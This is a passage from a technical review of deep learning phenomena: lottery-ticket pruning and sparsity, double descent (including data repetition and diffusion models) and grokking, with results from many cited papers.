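|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 80.9% | 3,058 |
| Concrete ticket search | 80.3% | 320 |
| SynFlow | 70.2% | 161 |
| SNIP | 67.7% | 160 |
| GraSP | 62.6% | 160 |

The new method came close to rewinding's accuracy in about a tenth of the computing time, but the full network scores about 92%, so none of these subnetworks matches it. The largest network in the study was ResNet-50, which scored 74.8% on ImageNet before pruning. With 90% of its weights removed, concrete ticket search reached 66.3% in 20.7 hours, and rewinding reached 71.3% in 35.2 hours. Concrete ticket search did better than rewinding with 99% removed, but Arora and Teuscher had sped up rewinding there by removing 54% of the weights per round, which may have made it less accurate. They acknowledge that their method cannot yet match rewinding at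 the levels of pruning where rewinding loses no accuracy. In these ImageNet runs, the search began only after the full network had trained for 18 of 90 epochs.

### Keeping only the signs

Oh and colleagues asked which part of a trained subnetwork's weights has to survive the reset. They kept the mask and the sign of each weight but replaced the sizes of the weights with new random values. They traced the initial failure of this method to the normalization layers, whose parameters lost their trained values in the reset. They then changed the pruning procedure so that the network learned to work with both trained and untrained values in these layers.

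With that change, a randomly initialized ResNet-50 reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet with 27% of its weights and 73.65% with 14%, compared with 75.26% for the full network. MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions, reached 59.17% with 21% of its weights, compared with 59.57% for the full network.

These results suggest that the exact initial values matter much less than Frankle and Carbin thought. But the signs come from a trained network, so the results are not evidence of luck in the random draw. A new random weight has the required sign about half the time, so the procedure must flip the signs of roughly half the remaining weights. Finding the signs and the mask also takes many rounds of training and pruning.

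Other researchers have looked for subnetworks that perform well without any weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an untrained vision transformer, ViT-base, with 90% of its weights removed. Guessing would give 10%, and the paper lists 85% for a ViT-base that was pruned and trained. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, since it uses labelled data.

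### Sparsity in language models

Arora and Teuscher note that nearly all work on lottery tickets still concerns image classification, but several teams had extended the hypothesis to BERT by the time *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* appeared in 2021. Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2020) found sparse subnetworks of pretrained BERT that could be fine-tuned about as well as the full model. These subnetworks started from pretrained weights, so they might reduce the compute needed for fine-tuning but cannot reduce the compute needed to pretrain the full model.

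For much larger models, researchers have had more success with pruning after training. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced SparseGPT, which prunes a trained language model one layer at a time. As it removes weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's outputs on sample text nearly the same. It removed at least half the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Iterative magnitude pruning would need three full pretraining runs to remove about as many.

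Pruning during pretraining is another option. Frantar and colleagues (2023) fitted a scaling law for image and text transformers that relates the loss to the number of remaining weights, the fraction removed and the amount of training data. For a fixed number of remaining weights, the best fraction to remove rose with the amount of data, so starting with a larger network and pruning it can be worthwhile if training is long enough. Neither approach depends on the initial weights, and both train the full network for at least part of the time.

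### Why removed weights save little time

A network with 90% of its weights removed needs only a tenth of the multiplications, but it rarely runs ten times as fast. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. When the zeros are scattered, the processor either multiplies by them anyway or has to look up where each remaining weight belongs, which interrupts the flow of data. Storing those positions also takes memory. If each remaining 16-bit weight is stored with a 16-bit position, removing half of the weights saves no memory.

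Some Nvidia processors can skip zeros if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this restricts which weights can be removed. *Structured pruning* avoids the need to skip individual zeros by removing whole units or channels, which leaves an ordinary, smaller network. But Liu and colleagues found that with structured pruning, the original initial weights gave no advantage at either learning rate. Mixture-of-experts models also run fast because they skip whole blocks of weights for each token.

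Rewinding has still been of some use. Frankle and colleagues cite work in which it matched or beat the usual ways of retraining a pruned network, and other work in which one subnetwork served several image tasks, which spreads the computation needed to find it across those tasks. But the original hope of training with less computation has not been realized. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that such phenomena matter much in practice. Their 2025 paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, quotes a 2023 interview in which Frankle advised against working on lottery tickets as a research area. Frankle no longer considered them the most interesting problem, but thought the original paper still had lessons for how researchers do science and which questions they choose.

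## Double descent and whether large-scale training shows it

Pruning can remove most of a trained network's weights with little harm, yet classical statistics suggests that surplus weights increase test error. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many also fits the noise in its training examples, so test error should fall and then rise as models grow. In *double descent*, test error falls again after peaking near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest model size at which a network can fit all its training data.

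The second fall in test error helped persuade researchers that very large networks need not overfit. The peak rarely appears in large-scale training, because a language model that sees its data only once stays far from the interpolation threshold. A similar peak does appear when a small part of the data is repeated many times.

### Least squares with too many features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the effect for linear regression. In their simplest case, each of n training examples has p features, which are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The target is

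y = x·β + noise

where β holds the p true coefficients. Their squares add up to r², and the noise has variance σ². Least squares chooses the coefficients with the lowest squared error on the training examples. If p is larger than n, infinitely many choices fit perfectly, and the method takes the one whose squares have the smallest sum. Gradient descent from zero ends at the same solution.

Let γ stand for p/n. For large n and p, the expected squared error on new examples, beyond the unavoidable σ², is

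σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

The terms with σ² are the *variance*, the error that comes from fitting noise. The term with r² is the *bias*. It appears beyond the threshold because n examples determine only n of the p directions in which the coefficients can vary, and the method sets the rest to zero. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the errors are:

| p/n | Bias | Variance | Total | Total with the best ridge penalty |
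|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 5, so close to the threshold least squares is worse than no model at all.

A case with two features and two training examples shows why. Suppose the examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both true coefficients are 1. The correct targets are 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second target to 2.2, the only coefficients that fit both examples are 0 and 2. An error of 0.1 has moved each coefficient by 1, because the examples differ by only 0.1 in one feature, and that feature's coefficient must account for the whole difference between their targets. When p equals n in a large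 table of random features, some example is nearly always close to a weighted combination of the others, which has the same effect.

With more examples than features, the other examples limit the effect of an error, and extra features limit it too. If the two examples also have a third feature, with values 1 and −1, the same error of 0.1 moves no coefficient of the smallest solution by more than 0.05, because the fit can spread the correction over three features. This is why the variance falls again beyond the threshold.

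The smallest model in the table is still the best, so the second fall in error alone doesn't make large models preferable. Whether they are depends on the data. If the p features capture only part of the signal, adding features improves the approximation, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold. If the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the error can keep falling as p grows. Hastie and colleagues consider this last case the closest match to neural networks.

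*Ridge regression* adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared training error, much as weight decay does for a network. The best value in this setting is

λ = σ²γ/r²

At p = n this gives λ = 0.2, and the error is 1.79 instead of unbounded. The last column of the table has no peak. The peak therefore comes from fitting noisy data exactly with barely enough parameters, and a well-chosen penalty prevents it.

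### From handwritten digits to wrong labels

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and showed it in several kinds of model. One was a network whose first layer stayed fixed at its random starting values. They trained only its output weights, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 random features, the network could not classify new digits at all, but with many more features it did better than the best small model.

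They also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digit images, without adding label noise. With ten classes, a network has to match 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 output values, and the peak appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. Below that size, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

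Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, moved to standard architectures and often replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers of many widths for 4,000 epochs, along with five-layer convolutional networks and small translation transformers. A selection of their results:

| Network and data | Wrong labels added | Peak as models grow | Peak during training |
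|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | No, only a plateau | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, translation | None | Yes | No |

In *epoch-wise* double descent, a large network's test error falls, rises while the network fits the last of its training labels, and falls again if training continues. Nakkiran and colleagues explained both kinds of peak with a quantity they called *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Widening the network or training it for longer increases this number. They proposed that test error peaks when it is close to the number of training examples.

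If test error peaks when a model is barely large enough to fit its training data, adding examples can do harm by bringing a larger model back to that threshold. "Deep Double Descent" reported this *sample-wise* effect in translation, where some transformers did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

Stopping training at the best moment removed most of these peaks, although ResNets on CIFAR-100 kept theirs even without wrong labels. Weight decay did not always help. A convolutional network trained with it on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels still had both peaks. This fits the regression result, where only a well-chosen penalty is guaranteed to work.

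More recent work supports the link with wrong labels but complicates the explanation. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong labels while its test loss rose, and after about 7,000 epochs its test loss began to fall. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the data about as well, but their test loss never fell a second time. So fitting every label is not enough to bring about the second descent. (Late improvement also occurs in grokking, but there test performance is poor until the late jump.)

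### Why scaling curves are smooth

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent generally does not appear in the language model scaling studies by Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022), or in the vision transformer study by Zhai et al. (2022). They suggest that regularization removes it, including the implicit regularization from early stopping and small-batch gradient descent.

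For language models, a simpler reason is the amount of data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 training tokens per parameter as the standard ratio, following Hoffmann and colleagues. Many developers use far more. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 850 per parameter. Treating tokens as examples and parameters as features, these ratios correspond to p/n of 0.05 and about 0.001, for which the regression formula gives a variance of 0.05σ² and 0.001σ². Although a transformer is not a linear regression, these ratios are clearly far from the threshold.

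A rough count of storage leads to the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2 nats per token. This means the model would need another 2.9 bits of information per token to get each one exactly right, or about 17 trillion bits for 5.93 trillion tokens. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each hold 0.11 trillion bits, about 150 times too few. A better model, with a lower loss, would need fewer bits, but not 150 times fewer.

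Single-pass training also makes it harder for a model of any size to fit its training examples exactly, because the networks in these experiments needed hundreds or thousands of passes to do so.

Vision transformers often see the same images many times, so regularization and very large datasets are more likely explanations for them. Belkin and colleagues doubted that most ImageNet classifiers were past the threshold. They estimated the number of parameters needed to fit a dataset by multiplying its examples by its classes. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand classes, so a network might need about a billion parameters to fit it, more than many ImageNet networks had. They thought the classical U-shaped curve described such cases better.

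### A small part of the data, repeated many times

Text collections contain duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality sources on purpose. Hernandez and colleagues tested how much harm this repetition does by training transformers of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new text and the other 10% came from a small pool of text repeated many times.

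With the total amount of repetition fixed, the harm peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. For the 800-million-parameter model, the worst case was a pool of 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the total, seen about 100 times. This raised its test loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repetition. A larger pool seen a few times or a tiny pool seen thousands of times did little damage.

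Hernandez and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Halving the 800-million-parameter model's size would raise its loss on new text from about 2.0 to 2.2. Memorizing the repeated text completely would lower the loss on that part to zero. If memorization used up half of the model's capacity, the average training loss would be

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still lower than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorization even at a large cost to everything else. A pool that is too large cannot be memorized, and a very small one takes up little capacity, so most of the harm falls in between.

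The worst point came where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. The model had reached an interpolation threshold for that text but was far from one for the whole dataset. When 90% of the tokens were repeated, the test loss also fell, rose and fell again within a single run. With 50% repeated, the rise became a long plateau.

Repetition damaged copying most. When only 3% of the tokens were repeated, the most harmful number of repeats affected ordinary test loss as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller, but it affected paragraph copying as much as making the model up to three times smaller. Scores on the prefix-matching test for induction heads also fell disproportionately.

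All of these models saw 100 billion tokens whatever their size, so the small ones had far more data per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with the data scaled to model size, using models of 34 to 344 million parameters and again making 10% of the tokens repeats. The intermediate peak was still there:

| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
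|---|---|---|
| Most harmful number of repeats | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Tokens in the repeated pool | about 50,000 | about 4.5 million |
| Compute wasted at that point | 19% | 33% |

The last row compares each run with one that reaches the same loss after training only on new text. The harm looks smaller when measured by loss, which was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. But loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. The percentages are approximate because they rest on a curve fitted to only six runs. The second descent is also modest. Loss at the peak was only 0.7% to 2.7% higher than at the worse of the two extremes, no repetition and the most repeats tested.

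Their fitted formula for the most harmful number of repeats is

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model it gives about 8 repeats, which is well within what a developer might choose for a favoured source. For 70 billion parameters it gives less than one, which is impossible, so the trend has to break down somewhere. The largest model they tested is 20 times smaller than 7 billion, and the figure of 8 is best read as a reason to run the experiment at that size.

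Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the peak in linear regression without adding noise to the targets. The regression uses only some of the features that determine the target, and the omitted features act as noise. Every copy of a repeated example has the same values for the omitted features, so averaging over the copies does not reduce this noise, and each copy gives it more weight in the fit. This explanation does not depend on attention or other details of transformers.

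### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers add random noise to each image and have the network predict that noise. They reuse each image thousands of times with different noise, so these models lack the protection of single-pass training.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on n small greyscale photographs of faces, each given m fixed noise patterns. They found a double descent peak roughly where the number of parameters equalled n × m × d, with d the number of pixels per image. This is a much larger network size than an ordinary regression on n images would suggest. With 2,048 images of 32 × 32 pixels and 8 noise patterns each, it is about 17 million parameters.

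After the peak, the test loss fell only to a plateau above its earlier minimum. A network that fits this training task perfectly moves every noisy input towards one of the training images, so it reproduces those images instead of producing new ones. In linear regression, choosing the smallest solution that fits can limit the damage from noise, but here extra parameters bring the network closer to a perfect fit, which is itself the problem.

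One standard diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained with about 2,000 noise patterns per image. If the same rule held, its test loss would peak at roughly 300 billion parameters, far more than anyone would use for 50,000 small images. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold in general, but it suggests that developers of diffusion models will see test loss rise without ever reaching the peak. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest test loss, that loss fell steadily as networks grew, with no peak. A common measure of image quality still had a peak, and they suspect this is because they chose the stopping point by loss rather than by image quality.

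### Does scarce data bring large models nearer the threshold?

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that developers have used up the best public text and now have to repeat it. Repeating a whole corpus is less harmful than repeating a small part of it many times. They cite a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which training for up to about four passes over the same data worked nearly as well as training on new text.

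More passes remove one obstacle by giving the model several chances to fit each token, but the storage limit remains. By the count used above, a model would need at least a trillion 16-bit parameters to store 5.93 trillion tokens exactly, and probably many more, because training does not use every bit of every weight for memorization. Models trained on most of the public web are therefore unlikely to reach the threshold soon, even with several passes.

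But for a smaller collection of ten billion tokens, perhaps all the good text in a less common language or a technical field, the same minimum is only about 2 billion parameters. Many models are larger, and training one on such a collection for dozens of epochs could reach the threshold. Stronger regularization is the obvious protection. In regression, the best ridge penalty grows with p/n, and when Baron and colleagues trained language models on repeated data, the best weight decay also rose with model size.

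There is little direct evidence on whether large models show double descent. Hernandez and colleagues and Chudnovsky and colleagues ran controlled experiments with repeated data, but only on models of up to about a billion parameters, and both groups repeated only part of the data.

### An old effect and a useful correction

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor unique to neural networks. He traces it to at least 1989, in work by Manfred Opper and colleagues. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes other early experiments, in which linear classifiers got worse and then better as researchers added training examples. The history and the regression formula both support Wilson. Belkin and colleagues also found the curve in random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

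According to Wilson, a flexible model generalizes well if it is also biased toward simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. It can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data follow a simple curve, it uses mostly the low powers. Wilson suggests that as a neural network gains parameters, simple solutions make up a larger share of the solutions that fit the data, so training finds them more easily. This is plausible and has some experimental support, but Wilson acknowledges that it is still an open question why larger networks are biased toward simpler solutions.

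The lesson that more parameters need not mean more overfitting has held up well. It corrected a textbook rule that would have discouraged people from building large networks. But extra parameters help only if training favors solutions that generalize to new data, as the diffusion models show. Large language models are weak evidence for this lesson. Wilson notes that many of them have fewer parameters than training tokens, so their success does not show that a model can fit its data exactly and still generalize.

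In practice, a developer who trains once on mostly new text has little reason to look for a double-descent peak. If some sources are repeated, Hernandez and colleagues suggest measuring the training loss on those sources separately. If that loss drops towards zero, the model is memorizing them, and this is probably hurting its performance on other text.

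## Grokking: generalization long after memorization

*Grokking* is when a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The network can answer every training question correctly but do no better than guessing on new ones for thousands of training steps, then learn the rule quite suddenly. Researchers at OpenAI and Google reported the effect in 2022, after training small transformers on arithmetic tables.

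Grokking is easy to reproduce in small networks, and researchers understand a few cases in detail. There is no good evidence that it occurs in its original form during language-model pretraining, although two recent papers report something similar.

### Half of a division table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters on operations such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The team trained it on half of the division table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries and tested it on the rest.

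The network got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. At the team's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training entries.

This was an extreme case, since the team had left out weight decay and extended the run to show how late generalization can begin. Long delays were typical when the training share was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With larger shares, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On the task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

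### A cheaper way to fit the data

According to the main explanation, a network can fit the table in two ways. It can memorize each answer, which is quick to learn but requires larger weights with each extra example, or it can compute the answers with a general rule, which takes longer to learn but requires no larger weights as examples are added. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the training loss is close to zero, so it gradually favours the solution that gives the same answers with smaller weights.

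Vikrant Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this account in 2023. Memorizing is more efficient than generalizing below some critical amount of data, so a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a much smaller dataset (*ungrokking*). Near the critical amount, a network should improve late but only partially (*semi-grokking*). *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that their experiments confirmed both predictions.

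Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the general rule that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. The network places every number on a circle and adds two numbers a and b by adding their angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score roughly proportional to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 when c is correct. With a single k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, which is almost as good. Five cosines rarely agree on a wrong answer. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When the team removed these five frequencies from the outputs, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%.

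Knowing the circuit, they could define *progress measures*, which track a network's progress towards the final solution before its test accuracy changes. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. *Excluded loss* is the training loss without them, which is high if the network no longer relies on memorized answers. The two measures divide training into phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorizes the training data and barely uses the five frequencies.
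2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit forms. Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and test loss drops suddenly.

So the general solution develops gradually, and the jump comes only when the memorized answers stop interfering with it. But the team had to work out the finished circuit by hand before it could define these measures, which are specific to one small task and do not predict when the jump will come.

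### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularization. But Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so the main account, which relies on weight decay, cannot explain every case.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed that a grokking network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, using the features it started with, and learns better features only later. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew during training.

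Their clearest example is a network learning the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The network needs on the order of D² examples if it keeps its starting features, but about D can be enough if it learns new ones. With between D and D² examples, it can fit the training data early but can generalize only after its features change. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes it lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small constant removes the delay. Adjusting this constant also removed grokking from the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

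Weight decay may be one of several forces that move a network out of the lazy regime. Without it, the change tends to come much later and less sharply, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025). However, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, and *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) found a similar delay in a linear classifier. A linear model cannot learn new features, so these delays must have another cause, and similar curves evidently can come from different mechanisms.

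The conditions for a delay are better established than its causes:

| Condition | Longer delay | Shorter delay or none |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Barely enough to generalize | Much more than enough |
| Weight decay | Weak | Stronger, up to a point |
| Starting weights or output scale | Large | Small |
| Starting features | Poorly suited to the task | Well suited |
| Useful signal in the input | Weak | Strong |

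Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, used over a thousand small models to map the effects of weight decay and other settings. With too little weight decay, a model only memorized. With more, it memorized and then generalized, and with more still, it generalized immediately. Too much prevented it from learning anything. The last row comes from a model that Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved mathematically in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. In their model, grokking doesn't require weight decay, and too much weight decay can keep test accuracy below the target. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which a researcher can correct instead of waiting for the model to generalize.

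### Why the definition does not fit pretraining

The original definition of grokking requires a fixed training set that the network finishes fitting and a test set from the same task. Single-pass pretraining has neither. Its training loss is effectively a test loss, so no long gap can open between the two. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data under their theory.

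Generalization could still lag behind memorization within a single skill. A language model learns many skills at different times, and averaging the loss across them could hide the separate jumps. Pearce and colleagues suggested that the largest models may be grokking many things at different speeds. Testing this requires a way to tell when a model has fitted the training examples for a given skill.

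Repeating data might bring pretraining closer to the original grokking experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is relevant because developers are running out of good text, and longer training might replace new data. But the division network needed about 110,000 passes over its data and Nanda and colleagues' network about 10,000, while language-model developers have good evidence for only about four passes over a whole corpus.

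### Checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delays between memorization and generalization in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints from near single-pass pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized from the step when its loss fell below a small threshold and then stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry questions.

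In each field, accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many texts. The team then grouped texts by when the model memorized them and questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and paired each group of texts with a group of questions on similar content. In the mathematics pairs they present, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off.

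The grouping largely guarantees curves of this shape. Texts selected because their loss settled at one step will show a plateau from that step, and questions selected because their answers became correct at a later step will show a jump there. Only the pairing of texts with questions could link the plateau to the jump, and that pairing is based on similar wording, which is weak evidence that a question depends on particular texts.

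The definition of memorization is also a problem, because a text can count as memorized before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalization. They also say that the single delayed jump across most of the data in the original experiments cannot be found in pretraining. Their results are good evidence that the model learns skills at different times and that some benchmark scores improve after the loss on related text has stabilized, but the results do not establish that the model first memorized those skills and then found a general rule.

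The team also examined the model's *routing*, meaning which experts (blocks of units) it activates for a text in each layer. They measured how many changes would turn one text's sequence of experts into another's, and how similar a text's routing was in neighbouring layers. After memorization, different texts came to share more of their routes, and each text's route became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value), while training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently.

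These correlations come from fewer than ten checkpoints of one model, because the team excluded checkpoints from before accuracy began its sustained rise. Almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with rising accuracy. The routing measures might still be a way to monitor training with little compute, but they would need to be tested on other models.

### Grammar in small language models

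In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize Li and colleagues for relying on fine-tuning and having no validation set. Their method stays closer to the original comparison of seen and unseen examples. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, and tested them on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

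For each pair they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the error and the context needed to recognize it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then measured how many steps later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, they found these lags:

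| Grammatical contrast | Example of the error | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "this sketches" | 100–500 |
| Subject and verb, with the verb changed | "Paula reference" | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, with the noun changed | "the student perform" | 300–900 |
| Irregular past forms | "the mushroom gone bad" | 500–600 |
| "There" with verbs that do not allow it | "there is willing to be" | 400–500 |

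The team compared each lag with the lags from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs into groups of the same sizes. They kept a contrast only if its lag was significant in at least two runs. One other contrast passed the earlier filters but showed no lag. Those filters removed most of BLiMP's 67 datasets, many because the models learned them too soon or never reached 80%, so the five contrasts are weak evidence of how common such delays are.

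The random divisions rule out group size as the explanation, but they do not control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to contain common words, and a small model probably learns common words first. A pair also counts as exposed even if its phrase first occurs near the end of the 2,000 steps, after the model has learned the contrast. A stronger test would remove chosen phrases from the training text and compare them with equally common phrases left in.

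Even if exposure does cause the lag, the models had not finished fitting the exposed pairs when they reached 80% accuracy. The team found that a continuous measure of preference for the grammatical sentence generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so there was no long plateau followed by a jump. Correct grammar came later for unexposed phrases, which is a useful finding about generalization but only an analogue of grokking.

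### Learning to combine facts

The best evidence that long training can produce something like reasoning comes from transformers trained on artificial facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that combine two facts. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to output the year Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step.

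An eight-layer transformer was trained on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many facts that combined them. It fitted the training data in about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations was at most 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, or over 1,000 passes over the data.

The efficiency argument explains the delay here too. In this run, memorizing meant storing about 270,000 combined facts as well as the 40,000 single ones. A model that looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 facts in all. The more combined facts there are for each single fact, the more storage this saves. When the ratio was 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data, so there was no real delay.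 Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio made little difference, which suggests that the mix of data matters more than the amount.

The model failed completely at combining facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million training steps. Training did not require its upper layers to store a copy of those facts. The model did generalize to such facts when the task was to compare two entities, so the failure depends on the type of reasoning.

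In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a transformer that repeats the same weights at every depth, so it can use one stored copy of a fact for either reasoning step. The model learned to combine facts it had seen only singly, but this took about a million training steps. When the team added training examples that used those facts in both positions, the model reached the same solution within 300,000 steps, so the long wait was unnecessary with enough suitable examples. In another variant, accuracy jumped late although the model did not find the intermediate entity, so a grokking curve alone does not show that a model has learned to reason step by step. Even the models that did find it could not use newly learned facts in the second reasoning step without much more training.

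All of these facts are random, and each entity and relation is usually a single token, so the models never have to deal with ambiguous language or facts worded in different ways. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) used more realistic data from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The original data had too few combined facts per single fact, so the team added more until the ratio was high enough for grokking. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of facts to combine, so teaching long chains of reasoning this way takes a lot of data. A model that writes out its intermediate steps avoids much of this difficulty.

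### How much grokking matters

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is rare outside small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required greatly enlarged starting weights. Measuring accuracy can also exaggerate the effect, because accuracy may jump while the loss changes gradually. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a similar case where a sharp rise in accuracy did not mean that the model had found the rule.

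The objection about measures does not apply to every case. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so the delay is real on either measure. The objection about realistic settings is stronger, because developers of large models have no known need to wait for grokking, and the conditions in the table above give them several ways to avoid it.

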